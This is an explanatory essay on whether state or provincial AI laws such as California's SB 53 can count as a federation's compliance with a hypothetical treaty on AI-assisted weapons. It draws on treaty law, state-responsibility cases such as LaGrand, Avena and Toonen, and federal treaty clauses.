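# Federal systems and subnational AI laws as evidence of national treaty compliance

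## What a treaty asks of a country whose AI rules are made by its states or regions

Countries that join a treaty usually have to change their own law to carry it out, and the body that oversees the treaty usually asks to see that law. If there were a treaty on dangerous uses of AI and the United States had joined it, the US government would have little to send if asked in December 2026. Federal criminal law forbids making biological and chemical weapons, but no federal statute places safety duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. The nearest thing is California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in effect since January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the nation.

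California could not have joined the treaty in this example, because the US Constitution bars states from making treaties. Its legislature can also repeal the statute without federal approval. Can the US government still cite the statute as proof that the United States is complying, and if so, what does the statute prove?

Congress could make the question easier by legislating, but it has mostly produced drafts. In August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed one enacted law, which deals with intimate images published without consent. A bill for federal oversight of frontier AI (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) went to House committees in July and was still there in September. Senate Democrats were debating how to set guardrails in the next Congress on 20 November, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on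 AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). The day before, Senator Hickenlooper's office released a letter in which he told two colleagues that the Senate was acting too slowly and asked for a plan to cover cyber and biological risks (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

### Federations

A federation is a country whose constitution divides lawmaking between a central government and constituent units, such as US states, Canadian provinces or German Länder. The units hold their powers under the constitution, so the central government cannot simply take them away. The division varies by country. The US Constitution lists the powers of Congress and leaves the rest to the states, while Canada's lists powers for both levels of government. In Germany, the federal parliament writes most of the important laws and the Länder administer most of them.

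For a treaty, it matters why a state or region is making the rules instead of the central government. Sometimes the constitution assigns it the subject. When Canada joins a treaty, the federal parliament gains no new power over provincial subjects, and the government may have to persuade ten provinces to act. In other cases the central government has the power but has not used it. The United States looks much closer to that position on frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act's summary describes its subject as AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", which the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate. If Congress can close a gap and doesn't, the obstacle is political, and a treaty body is likely to be less willing to excuse that than a constitutional limit.

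### Why treaty bodies collect laws

An implementing law is a domestic law that gives effect to a treaty duty. CBW Events, which reports on weapons meetings in Geneva, calls a treaty without effective implementation "essentially just a declaration of intent". Most treaties need an implementing law because they bind governments, while the people whose behaviour matters often work outside government. In most countries, a treaty alone does not make it a crime for a chemist to make a nerve agent; a national statute has to create the offence, set the penalty and assign someone to investigate.

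The Chemical Weapons Convention is a typical example. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* explains that Article VII requires every party to adopt the necessary measures, especially penal legislation, and then report them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention. Article VI also requires parties to regulate and oversee work with toxic chemicals.

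Such a law also helps a government collect the information it must report under a treaty. In Britain, that law is the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes declarations to the OPCW that draw on data submitted by companies, universities and public bodies. The declaration of the past year's activity is due within 90 days of the year's end. Forecasts for Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled group, are due 90 days before the year begins, and those for Schedules 2 and 3 are due 60 days before. A government that had to rely on voluntary reporting would miss these deadlines or submit guesses.

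The August 2025 status report by the OPCW (2025) counted 193 parties, of which 166 had reported implementing legislation. That legislation covered all of what the OPCW calls the initial measures in 130 parties and some of them in 36. The remaining 27 had adopted no law, had not sent in the information, or both. The initial measures are fairly basic and include a national authority and a legal basis for making regulations. A paper that the OPCW (2025) posted that December argues that a comprehensive framework also needs controls on exports, imports and transfers, security rules for chemicals, and oversight of research with both peaceful and military uses. It also notes that only two more parties had reported legislation than the year before.

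Counting statutes is often a better way to police weapons than the alternatives, because statutes are public and foreign lawyers can read them without the host country's permission. Activity inside a laboratory is much harder to see. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, notes that remote verification is difficult without consent, and recalls that early arms control efforts even considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons. As an extreme case, he cites the US bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show weapons production. Monitoring from abroad what people type into an AI model would be even harder.

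A statute proves only that someone has the power to act, not that they use it or that the government obeys its own law. Russia's criminal code forbids the production of chemical weapons, yet in 2018 the British government held Russia responsible for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury. Counts of statutes are also unreliable. The OPCW's status report mentions discrepancies in what parties submit and attributes them partly to poor national record-keeping. A national government that loses track of its own laws is unlikely to do better with the laws of fifty US states.

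### Passing a law and achieving a result

What a subnational law can prove about treaty compliance depends on the kind of duty the treaty imposes. The International Law Commission (1977), the UN body that drafts rules of international law, distinguished obligations to adopt "a particular course of conduct" from obligations to achieve "a specified result". A duty to enact a criminal ban is of the first kind, and a party meets it by passing the law. A duty to ensure that nobody in the country gets AI help with a weapon is of the second kind, and the party may choose how to meet it.

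Lawyers have criticised this distinction for decades. In a later debate at the International Law Commission, one speaker accepted that it was useful for explanation but doubted that it belonged in a codified text, and described the main UN covenant on economic and social rights as a delicate mix of the two. According to a text in the online collection of CEJIL, a human rights organisation, the distinction has had no real effect on international case law. The text also lists other critics, including the jurist Pierre-Marie Dupuy, who found the distinction imprecise and incomplete. The Commission left it out of its final articles in 2001. The term "obligation of conduct" can also mislead. *Obligations of conduct in the international law on climate change* (Mayer, 2018) uses it to mean a duty to make an honest effort whatever the outcome, which is much weaker than a duty to pass a specific law.

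The critics are probably right that real treaties don't divide neatly into those that require a law and those that require an outcome. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires both, since each party must take any necessary measures "to prohibit and prevent" the development of biological weapons. Still, anyone judging evidence needs some version of the distinction, because it determines which evidence to ask for.

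A federation might have four frontier developers in a state with a strict, well-run AI law and a fifth in a state with no AI law. It would fail a treaty duty to pass a law that binds every developer in the country, even if none of the five had ever helped anyone do harm. It might still meet a duty to achieve a result, partly because of the strict law. But if the fifth developer's model then helped someone make a pathogen, the federation would fail that duty too, and the other state's law would be no defence.

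The central government's options also depend on whether the treaty requires a law or a result. If it requires a law that only the constituent units can pass, the central government relies on them to keep its promise. If it requires a result, the central government can try other routes, such as export controls, conditions on public contracts or money for units that cooperate, but a treaty body will find it harder to check whether the government has succeeded.

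Article IV also says that each party acts "in accordance with its constitutional processes". The phrase appears to let a federation decide who passes the law, but it does not clearly excuse the federation if nobody passes it.

### An invented treaty to test the evidence

No treaty bans AI help with weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention covers biological weapons however people design them, but it places no duties on AI developers. The Council of Europe's AI Convention, opened for signature in 2024, is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. UN talks on autonomous weapons concern a separate issue, weapons that pick or attack targets with little or no human supervision. The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* (2026) reported that delegates had agreed in November to continue those talks for another two years.

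A treaty does not seem close either. Lewis sees little interest in formal agreements, doubts that China and Russia want a serious discussion, and thinks that every additional participant makes a deal harder. He concedes that legislation can help if it makes US proposals more credible, which is a reason to care about the quality of domestic law before negotiations begin.

Without a real treaty, the evidence needs an imaginary one to meet. The illustrative treaty is invented. No government has proposed it. It has three duties:

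1. Prohibit. Each party must make it a crime, for anyone under its jurisdiction, to use or knowingly supply AI to help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks.
2. Supervise. Each party must keep the developers of the most capable AI models under the supervision of a public authority that can demand information and order changes.
3. Report. Each party must regularly tell a treaty body what laws it has, who enforces them and what serious incidents have occurred.

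The duties to prohibit, supervise and report all have counterparts in the chemical weapons regime's penal legislation, industry oversight and declarations. A country meets the duty to prohibit by passing a law. The duty to supervise requires both a statute to create the authority and years of actual supervision. The national government alone is responsible for reporting, but it can report only what it is able to find out.

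### Four questions for a subnational law

How far a state or regional law counts toward compliance with this treaty depends on whether its content matches the treaty duty, whether it covers everyone it must, whether anyone enforces it, and whether it will last.

The first check is whether the content of a state law matches the treaty obligation, because a mismatch is easy to miss. A treaty official searching the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) would find a reference to expert-level assistance in creating chemical and biological weapons, but it is part of the definition of "catastrophic risk". The statute chiefly requires large developers to publish how they handle such risks and to report on them, and it does not make the assistance itself a crime. It might therefore count towards a treaty duty to supervise, but not towards a duty to prohibit.

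A law can also match the treaty duty exactly but bind too few people. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the California law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. The illustrative treaty's ban has no such threshold, so a smaller model that gave useful weapons advice would also breach it. The national duty also covers the whole country, while the power of a state or region generally doesn't extend that far. Even nearly complete coverage may not satisfy a treaty. According to commentary on the law of state responsibility that IHRDA, an African human rights institute, reproduces in its case-law database, a breach may exist even where conduct is only partly contrary to the obligation.

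On enforcement, a treaty body would want to know which office is responsible, what powers and staff it has, and what it has done with them. In a federation, it would also want to know which government holds the records. Under the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, large developers send summaries of certain risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, so the US government would owe the treaty body a report on records held by a state agency. In Britain, by contrast, the same government collects the chemical data and owes the declaration to the OPCW.

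Finally, treaties are meant to run for decades, but a state or regional law can disappear in one legislative session if the state or region repeals it or the central government overrides it. An override is a current risk in the United States. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House draft from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress removed those laws without putting anything equivalent in their place, the country would lose its evidence of compliance.

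Good answers to some of these questions cannot make up for a bad answer to another. A law can be well funded, permanent and universal, but if it addresses the wrong subject, it does not help the country meet its treaty duty. Gaps in coverage are less serious, because another state's or region's law may cover the people the first leaves out.

The European Union's members are countries that have given it lawmaking power over some subjects. It is not a federation, but it can join treaties itself, and then the same problem arises one level higher. A treaty body would have one main text to read, the EU AI Act, but enforcement is split. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, while market surveillance authorities in the 27 member states enforce the rules on AI systems. To learn whether authorities are applying the Act, the treaty body might need answers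 from at least 28 offices.

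## Who answers for a constituent unit, and who can correct it

When a state, province or region breaks a treaty, international law treats the country as having broken it. The national government can't defend itself by pointing out that the constitution left the subject to the unit, or that it opposed what the unit did. Governments have accepted this rule for about a century. Correcting a breach is harder, because someone inside the country has to change the unit's law or restrain its officials, and some national governments lack the power to do either.

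### The international rule

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets the rules for other treaties. Under Article 27, a party may not use its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty. The one exception, in Article 46, concerns how a country joined. A country can sometimes avoid being bound if its consent plainly violated a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties. It might have an argument if its president ratified without the legislature's required approval, but not if its provinces later refused to cooperate.

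Under Article 29, a treaty binds each party across its whole territory unless the parties intended otherwise. A federation that joined the illustrative treaty would therefore have to supervise AI developers in every state or province, including those whose governments had campaigned against joining. Negotiators sometimes soften this obligation with a federal clause, but the other parties have to agree to it.

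The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but never ratified it. That makes little difference here, because the principle behind Article 27 is older than the convention and applies as customary law. In 1932 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, wrote that a country could not cite its own constitution against another country to evade its obligations.

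The International Law Commission supplied the remaining rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, where "state" means a country. The articles are not a treaty, but international courts cite them often. Under Article 3, only international law determines whether an act is internationally wrongful, even if the act was legal at home. The drafters wrote "internal law" rather than "national law" partly because some legal systems use "national law" only for the statutes of the central legislature, and they wanted to cover provincial and local rules too. Article 4 attributes the conduct of any of a country's organs to the country, whether the organ is legislative, executive or judicial, senior or junior, central or regional.

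Suppose that a US state makes AI developers report serious incidents, and the state agency that receives the reports stops reading them. If the United States had joined the illustrative treaty, the reasoning would go like this:

1. The agency failed to do something. Omissions count in the same way as acts.
2. The agency is an organ of the United States, because state law makes it a public authority. A country can't avoid this by declaring a public body independent, as some do with their police.
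3. Its officials were acting in their official capacity. The answer would be the same if they had exceeded their powers or ignored instructions.
4. The failure therefore belongs to the United States, even if nobody in Washington knew about it or could have ordered the agency to do better.
5. Only at this point does anyone need to open the treaty, since attributing conduct to a country doesn't make the conduct wrongful. If the treaty requires a public authority to supervise developers and no other authority was doing so, the United States is in breach.

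Private companies are treated differently from constituent units. If a company's model helps someone plan an attack, that help is not an act of the country, and the country answers only for its own failure to take the steps the treaty required. The usual comparison is with a crowd storming an embassy. The host country isn't responsible for what the crowd does, but it is responsible if its police did not try to protect the building.

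Tribunals have applied the rule to federations since the nineteenth century. In the *Montijo* case of the 1870s, the United States won compensation from Colombia after rebels seized an American steamer in Panama, then a state of the Colombian federation. In 1929 a French-Mexican claims commission held that a federation answers for its units even where its constitution gives the central government no control over them. When the organisers of a 1930 conference in The Hague asked governments whether a country was responsible for the acts of its provinces and communes, every government that replied said yes.

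The rule exists mainly because most constituent units can't make treaties, so a foreign government has no agreement with Arizona or Sicily to enforce and can hold only the national state responsible. Where a unit can make its own agreements, as Swiss cantons can on some subjects, the other party may have agreed to seek redress only from the unit, in which case the federation is not involved.

### Arizona and Texas

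The rule is clear, but it can achieve little when a constituent unit refuses to cooperate, as a series of death penalty cases against the United States shows.

In 1982, Arizona authorities arrested two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, and a state court later sentenced both to death. The Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires officials to tell arrested foreigners without delay that they can ask their consulate for help, but nobody told the LaGrands. When they complained in federal court, the judges refused to consider the point because the brothers had not raised it earlier in state court. US lawyers call this rule procedural default.

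Arizona executed Karl on 24 February 1999 and scheduled Walter's execution for 3 March. On the evening of 2 March, Germany applied to the International Court of Justice, the UN court that decides disputes between countries. The court issued its order in *LaGrand (Germany v. United States of America)* (1999) the next day, without a hearing. It told the United States to take "all measures at its disposal" to prevent the execution while the case continued, and to send the order to the governor of Arizona. In its reasoning, the court added that the governor was obliged to act in line with the country's international undertakings.

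International courts rarely describe the duties of a subnational official. Arizona was not a party to the consular treaty and could not have appeared in The Hague, and the order contained no means of making its governor obey. The passage is therefore best read as identifying the person whose decision would put the United States in breach. The judges added that the case did not concern the right of US states to use the death penalty.

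The State Department forwarded the order without comment. The governor had already rejected a recommendation from Arizona's clemency board to postpone the execution. Two hours before the scheduled time, Germany then asked the US Supreme Court to stop the execution and lost by seven votes to two. The justices cited the lateness of the request and doubts about their jurisdiction, according to FindLaw, a legal information site. Arizona executed Walter LaGrand the same day.

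Germany continued the case and asked the International Court of Justice to rule that the United States had disregarded the order. In 2001 the court ruled that it had, and confirmed that such orders are binding. The court accepted that the order had not required the United States to use powers it did not have, but found that US authorities had not taken every step they could.

Mexico then brought a much larger case, *Avena*. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had violated the consular rights of 51 named Mexicans and must provide "review and reconsideration" of their convictions and sentences, by means it chose itself. One of them was José Ernesto Medellín, who was on death row in Texas for his part in the murder of two teenage girls. In February 2005 President George W. Bush issued a memorandum saying that state courts would give effect to the judgment.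 A week later, his government gave notice that it was leaving the protocol that had allowed Mexico to sue.

The highest criminal court in Texas refused to follow the memorandum. The US Supreme Court, in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), sided with Texas by six votes to three. Nobody disputed that *Avena* bound the United States internationally. But US law distinguishes between self-executing treaties, which courts apply directly, and non-self-executing treaties, which have no domestic force until Congress passes an implementing law. The majority held that the relevant treaties were non-self-executing. It read the UN Charter's statement that each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court of Justice's decisions as a promise of future action by the political branches. It also noted that the Charter's only remedy for disobedience is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United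 States has a veto.

The President's memorandum failed for a related reason. If the Senate approves a treaty on the understanding that it will need legislation, the President can't enact that legislation alone. The federal government had taken a modest view of its own powers a decade earlier, when the International Court of Justice asked it to stop Virginia from executing a Paraguayan citizen, Angel Breard. The Secretary of State wrote to Virginia's governor asking him to delay the execution, and government lawyers told the Supreme Court that their options in a federal system included "only persuasion".

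Justice Stevens voted with the majority in *Medellín* but wrote separately to say that Texas should comply anyway. He thought the duty to comply fell on the states as well as the federal government, and that Texas had a special responsibility because its own failure had caused the problem. He considered a review a very small burden for Texas and pointed out that Oklahoma had accepted the same burden. In 2004 an Oklahoma court ordered a hearing for another of the 51 Mexicans, and the governor commuted his death sentence the same day. A constituent unit could therefore correct the problem without an order from Washington.

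Mexico returned to the International Court of Justice, which on 16 July 2008 ordered the United States to prevent the executions of Medellín and four other men until their cases had received the required review. Texas executed Medellín on 5 August without that review.

The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 19 January 2009* found unanimously that the United States had breached the July order. The judges described the duty from *Avena* as an obligation of result, so serious efforts that fell short would not satisfy it. Obstacles in domestic law did not excuse the United States from that duty, and if its chosen method failed, it had to find another quickly. However, the judges lacked jurisdiction to decide whether the execution also violated the *Avena* judgment, and they said *Avena* had never required US courts to apply it directly.

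In that case, the federal government told the judges that it spoke for every level of government in the United States and was responsible for all of them, and that Texas's own view of the judgment was irrelevant. A treaty body could hold it to the same position on AI. If the United States cited a state law as proof of compliance, and that state's attorney general then read the law more narrowly, the federal government would still have to answer for the resulting gap in compliance.

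Members of Congress introduced bills to implement *Avena*, but none became law. Texas executed three of the other four men named in the July order, in 2011, 2017 and 2018. The breach was avoidable under the US Constitution. Texas could have granted the reviews voluntarily, and Congress could have required them, as the Supreme Court had made clear.

### Tasmania

Australia handled a conflict with one of its states differently. Tasmania's criminal code still banned sex between men, even in private between consenting adults, after the other five Australian states had repealed similar laws. Nicholas Toonen, a gay rights campaigner, complained about the ban to the Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that oversees the UN's covenant on civil and political rights.

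In *Toonen v. Australia* (1994), the federal government conceded to the Human Rights Committee that Tasmania's laws interfered arbitrarily with Toonen's privacy, but in the same submission it passed on the Tasmanian government's denial. Tasmania argued that the laws protected public health and morals. The committee rejected both justifications, found that Australia had violated the covenant, and named repeal as an effective remedy. It asked Australia to report on its response within 90 days.

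Australia conceded the point, but the finding still went against it. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Report of the Human Rights Commissioner*, which deals with the same Tasmanian provisions, accepts that Australia is accountable for violations by federal, state and territory governments.

Tasmania had last prosecuted someone under the provisions in 1984, but the committee still held that their existence interfered with Toonen's privacy, because a habit of not prosecuting was no guarantee for the future. The committee counted the better laws of the other five states against Tasmania rather than in Australia's favor, as one sign that the provisions weren't needed to protect morals. A treaty body could treat AI laws the same way. If several US states supervised frontier developers without difficulty, the United States would find it harder to argue that supervision was impractical in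 the rest.

Australia's federal parliament passed the Human Rights (Sexual Conduct) Act later in 1994. According to Remedy Australia, a group that tracks the country's responses to UN human rights findings, the Act effectively decriminalised consensual sex between adults throughout Australia. The Act could do this because the Australian constitution makes federal law prevail over conflicting state law. Tasmania removed the old provisions from its code in 1997.

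Politics explains the different outcomes better than the two constitutions or the strength of the legal duty. The Australian government agreed with Toonen, and only one state still had such a law, whereas a US implementing law would have reopened the cases of convicted murderers in several states. Both national legislatures had the power they needed, so someone who had read only the constitutions would have expected Congress to be able to fix its problem about as easily as Australia's parliament did. Australia also acted on the weaker legal demand, since the committee's findings are not binding in the way that an order of the International Court of Justice is.

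Sometimes the constituent unit makes the correction itself. The complaint in *Ballantyne v. Canada* was about Quebec's ban on outdoor commercial signs in languages other than French. The committee found Canada in violation in 1993, and Quebec relaxed the ban later that year. An article on the Australian case, *Toonen v Australia*, compares it with *Ballantyne*, in which the Canadian and Quebec governments also made separate submissions to the committee, though they disagreed less than the governments in *Toonen*.

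### Who can pass the implementing law

In the United States and Australia, the central legislature could have overridden the unit, but not every federation gives its legislature that power. When the central government makes a treaty on a subject that normally belongs to the units, its legislature gains the power to carry the treaty out in the United States but not in Canada.

The American answer came from a dispute over migratory birds. In 1916 the United States and Britain, acting for Canada, agreed to protect birds that cross the border, and two years later Congress restricted hunting to implement the treaty. Missouri sued a federal game warden, arguing that wild game belonged to the states. Its case had some support, because two federal courts had ruled that a bird protection law passed before the treaty exceeded the powers of Congress.

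Missouri's lawyers warned that if a treaty could expand federal power over game, the President and the Senate could use treaties to take over state laws on quarantine, health and elections. The federal government replied that the Constitution forbids the states to make treaties, so if the national government could not do something by treaty, nobody could. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the federal game warden. Justice Holmes reasoned that if the treaty was valid, the statute was too, because the Constitution lets Congress pass laws necessary and proper for carrying out federal powers. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Missouri v. Holland (1920)* notes that the justices acknowledged that the same statute might have exceeded Congress's powers without the treaty.

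The decision is still good law, although the Supreme Court avoided reconsidering it in *Bond v. United States* (2014), a case about a chemical weapons statute. For frontier AI, Congress could probably rely on its power over interstate commerce instead.

In 1935 Canada's parliament passed three statutes, on weekly rest, minimum wages and hours of work, to carry out international labour conventions. In *Reference as to Whether the Parliament of Canada Had Legislative Jurisdiction* (1936), the Supreme Court of Canada split evenly on whether parliament had the power to pass them, so the question went to the Privy Council in London, then Canada's highest court of appeal. The Privy Council struck down all three in *The Attorney General of Canada v The Attorney General of Ontario* (1937), which lawyers call the *Labour Conventions* case. It held that the national government could make the treaties,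 but only the provinces could pass the laws to carry them out, because the subject still belonged to the provinces.

The following table compares these two countries with three other federations.

| Country | Can the central legislature implement a treaty on the units' subjects? | What limits it | Why it would rely on the units' laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, if the treaty is valid (*Missouri v. Holland*, 1920). A non-self-executing treaty has no domestic force until Congress acts. | Congress cannot order state legislatures or state officials to do the work. | By choice |
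| Canada | No. A treaty adds nothing to the federal parliament's powers (*Labour Conventions*, 1937). | Provinces must legislate on provincial subjects. | By necessity on those subjects |
| Australia | Yes, under its power over external affairs (*Tasmanian Dam*, 1983). | The law must be a suitable way of carrying out the treaty and may not cripple the states as governments. | By choice |
| India | Yes. Article 253 of the constitution gives parliament this power expressly. | The states run most policing. | By choice for passing laws, often by necessity for enforcing them |
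| Germany | In practice no, where a subject belongs exclusively to the Länder. | Under the Lindau Agreement (1957), the federal government seeks their consent before such a treaty binds Germany. | By necessity on those subjects |

Australia's parliament could act so quickly for Toonen because of the *Tasmanian Dam* case. Tasmania wanted to dam the Gordon River in an area on the World Heritage List, and the federal government passed a law to stop it, relying partly on the World Heritage Convention. The High Court of Australia upheld the main parts of that law by four votes to three. Since then, joining a treaty has reliably allowed the federal parliament to legislate on subjects that would otherwise belong to the states.

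Article 253 of India's constitution expressly lets parliament make any law, for the whole country or part of it, to implement a treaty or a decision made at an international conference. Parliament used that power for its 1981 law on air pollution, citing the 1972 UN conference in Stockholm. But the police mostly answer to the states, so a national ban on AI help with weapons would still depend on state police for many investigations.

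Germany's arrangement grew out of a case its federal government lost. In March 1957 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Germany's 1933 treaty with the Vatican was still in force, but that the federal government could not make Lower Saxony follow the treaty's rules on schools, because schools were the responsibility of the Länder. That November, the federal government and the Länder reached a compromise in Lindau. They did not settle who may make treaties on Länder subjects, but the federal government agreed to obtain the Länder's consent before committing Germany on a subject that is exclusively theirs. This makes it less likely that a Land will object after Germany has committed itself, but a Land that has consented still has to pass the law that implements the treaty.

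In the United States, Congress can regulate AI developers directly, and its law would override conflicting state laws, but it can't make state governments carry out its policies. The Supreme Court held in *New York v. United States* (1992) that Congress could not order states to legislate on radioactive waste, and in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that it could not make local police chiefs run background checks on gun buyers. Lawyers call this the rule against commandeering. The Court has never decided whether a treaty would change it.

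Under the illustrative treaty, the United States could cite California's SB 53 as evidence of compliance, but Congress could not order California's Office of Emergency Services to supervise developers more closely. It probably couldn't stop California from repealing the statute either. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that had kept New Jersey from lifting its own ban on sports betting. If Congress wanted the rules in SB 53 to last, it would have to enact them itself or pay the state to keep them.

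It is less clear whether Congress could make California hand over its records. The majority in *Printz* expressly declined to decide whether federal laws that only require states to provide information are constitutional. The reporting duty under the illustrative treaty might fall into that undecided category. A careful federal government would get the state's agreement before promising the records to a treaty body.

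### What this means for the evidence

The attribution rule can also work in a federation's favour. If a refusal by Texas counts as a refusal by the United States, a statute passed by California should count as a step taken by the United States. The International Law Commission wrote its rules to decide who answers for breaches, not how a treaty body should weigh evidence of compliance, but it would be strange to count only the bad conduct of constituent units.

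Unless a treaty demands national legislation, a treaty body has no good reason to reject a law just because a state or province passed it. The *Avena* judgment supports this, because it left the choice of means to the United States. The International Court of Justice found that the review belonged in the courts and that clemency alone was not enough, but hearings in the Texas courts might have been enough without a federal statute.

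However, attributing a constituent unit's law to the national state does not make that law apply elsewhere in the country. In *Toonen*, Australia was in violation because of one state's law, even though the other five states had acceptable laws.

A treaty body should also ask why the central government is relying on its constituent units. If the government could legislate but has chosen not to, it has taken an avoidable risk. That risk may be sensible, since states can sometimes act sooner than a divided Congress, and a good state law is much better evidence than a federal bill stuck in committee. But the central government can't then disclaim responsibility if a state repeals its law, and it should be able to tell the treaty body what it would do in that case.

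Where the central government has no power to legislate, a national statute would be unconstitutional, so the laws of the units may be the only evidence it can offer. Which level of government has that power can vary from one treaty duty to the next. Criminal law is a federal subject in Canada, so its parliament could make it a crime to supply AI help for a weapon, and a collection of provincial laws would be a poor substitute. It is less clear who could legislate on the supervision of developers, because provinces regulate most business within their borders, while the federal parliament has powers over trade between provinces and matters of national concern. If Canadian courts decided that supervision belonged to the provinces, Canada might have to rely on ten provincial statutes, plus a federal law for the territories, to prove that it complies with the treaty.

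The treaty body would then have to check every provincial law, and check again whenever a developer moved to a province without one. This is more work than reading one national law, but the treaty body would have accepted that work when it let Canada join on those terms.

### Is full responsibility unfair?

One objection is that we usually hold people responsible for things they can control. If Ontario refused to pass an AI law and Canada's national government had no power to pass one for it, a finding against Canada would penalise the government that had tried to comply. It might also discourage federations from joining treaties. The United States made a similar objection in the Breard case, arguing that it could only use persuasion.

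The main reply is that a federation joins voluntarily. Its government knows its own constitution better than the other parties do, and it can ask its provinces to commit themselves before it ratifies, as Germany does with its Länder. It can also ask for a federal clause, or stay out. If it promises performance throughout its territory and misjudges what Ontario will do, countries that have no dealings with Ontario should not have to bear the consequences.

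The excuse would also be easy to abuse. If a division of powers reduced a country's duties, federations would owe less than centralised countries for the same benefits, and any government could escape a treaty by giving its regions power over the subject. Some governments would presumably never do this, but a treaty on mass-casualty weapons has to account for those that would.

A finding of responsibility establishes who must put things right, which is not quite the same as assigning blame. Unless the treaty requires it, nobody has to prove that the central government intended the breach or was careless about it. Negotiators can also choose how much to demand. The *LaGrand* order required all measures at the country's disposal, which a weak central government can satisfy by trying hard enough, while *Avena* required an outcome. A treaty drafted in the *LaGrand* style would be fairer to a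 country like Canada, but the treaty body would have to judge how hard the government had tried. That is difficult from outside, and a government can easily exaggerate its efforts.

The objection has more force when the law changes after a country has joined a treaty. Canada ratified the labour conventions in 1935, three years after the Privy Council upheld federal power to carry out a radio convention, so its government had decent grounds to expect that it could implement them. Then it lost the *Labour Conventions* case and had international duties that only the provinces could fulfil. It is hard to see what the government should have done differently, except get every province's agreement first.

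Even so, that would not mean the other parties should have released Canada. Its government could still bargain with the provinces, and it could withdraw if the treaty allowed. Withdrawal mostly affects future duties and claims. When the United States left the protocol in 2005, it closed off new lawsuits about consular rights, but it still owed the reviews that *Avena* had ordered. The treaty body could reasonably give a country in Canada's position time and accept a plan that depended on provincial laws, while still recording that the duty was unmet.

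## Federal clauses and what they remove from a party's duties

A federation that wants to avoid Canada's position in 1937 can ask for different terms before it joins a treaty, usually through a federal clause, which sets out how the treaty applies to federations. Some of these clauses leave a federation with the same duties as every other party, while others require it only to notify its provinces of the treaty's provisions on certain subjects.

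Federal clauses date from at least 1919, when the original constitution of the International Labour Organization (ILO) allowed a federation with limited treaty powers to treat a labour convention as a recommendation. The drafters included this provision largely to accommodate the United States, which did not join until 1934.

### Clauses that cover every part of the country

The UN's covenant on civil and political rights, which Nicholas Toonen used against Australia, has the strictest kind of federal clause. Article 50 extends the covenant "to all parts of federal States without any limitations or exceptions". A treaty normally covers a party's whole territory anyway, so a clause like this adds little to the duty itself. It mainly prevents a federation from arguing later that the negotiators meant to exclude its provinces.

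When the United States joined the covenant in 1992, it attached an understanding, which is a statement of how a party interprets a treaty. Under it, the federal government would implement the covenant where it had jurisdiction, and state and local governments would do so elsewhere. The federal government promised to take "measures appropriate to the Federal system" to help bring about compliance in the areas left to state and local governments.

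The understanding does not seem to release the United States from Article 50. Its label doesn't settle the matter, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a statement that changes a treaty's legal effect is a reservation whatever the state calls it. But the first Bush administration told the Senate that it did not intend to limit what the United States was undertaking, and only wanted other parties to know how a federal system would carry it out. In its 2014 review, the Human Rights Committee similarly reminded the United States that the covenant binds the country as a whole. The understanding therefore seems to identify whose laws a treaty body should ask for, without excusing the United States if some of those laws don't exist.

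Australia joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1980 with a reservation that affected Article 50. In 1984 it replaced the reservation with a declaration that federal, state and territory authorities would each act within their own powers. That declaration was in place when the Human Rights Committee found against Australia over Tasmania's criminal code.

### Clauses that divide the duties

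The 1951 Refugee Convention goes much further in excusing federations. Under Article 41, the federal government's obligations are "the same as those of Parties which are not Federal States" where the federal legislature has jurisdiction. Where jurisdiction lies with constituent units that the constitution does not oblige to legislate, the federal government must bring the provisions to their attention "with a favourable recommendation".

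The 1951 Refugee Convention requires states to treat refugees the same as nationals in elementary education. In Canada, the provinces govern schools. If a province turned refugee children away, Canada could argue under Article 41 that it had done its duty by recommending that the province admit them. France, which is not a federal state, would be in breach if a French school turned them away.

Article 41 also contains a duty that is more useful for collecting evidence. If another party asks, a federation must supply a statement of the law and practice of the federation and its units, showing how far they have given effect to a particular provision. The federation must therefore disclose gaps in implementation on request, even where the clause reduces its substantive duties.

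The New York Convention of 1958, under which courts enforce foreign arbitration awards, has nearly the same clause in Article XI. Ontario shows why a statement of law can be useful. The province passed a statute in 1986 to implement the convention, repealed it two years later and adopted a model law with very similar enforcement rules, and gave the convention itself the force of law again only in 2017. Someone counting implementing statutes between 1988 and 2017 would have recorded a failure, but reading the model law would have shown that Ontario's courts could enforce foreign awards on much the same terms.

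Article 34 of the World Heritage Convention (1972) divides duties in the same way but leaves out the statement of law. A party's duties under such clauses depend heavily on its constitution. Australia's parliament could protect Tasmania's Gordon River under its power over external affairs, so the part of Article 34 on federal subjects applied, and Australia had the same duties as a centralised country. If parliament had lacked that power, Australia would only have had to recommend that Tasmania adopt the convention's provisions.

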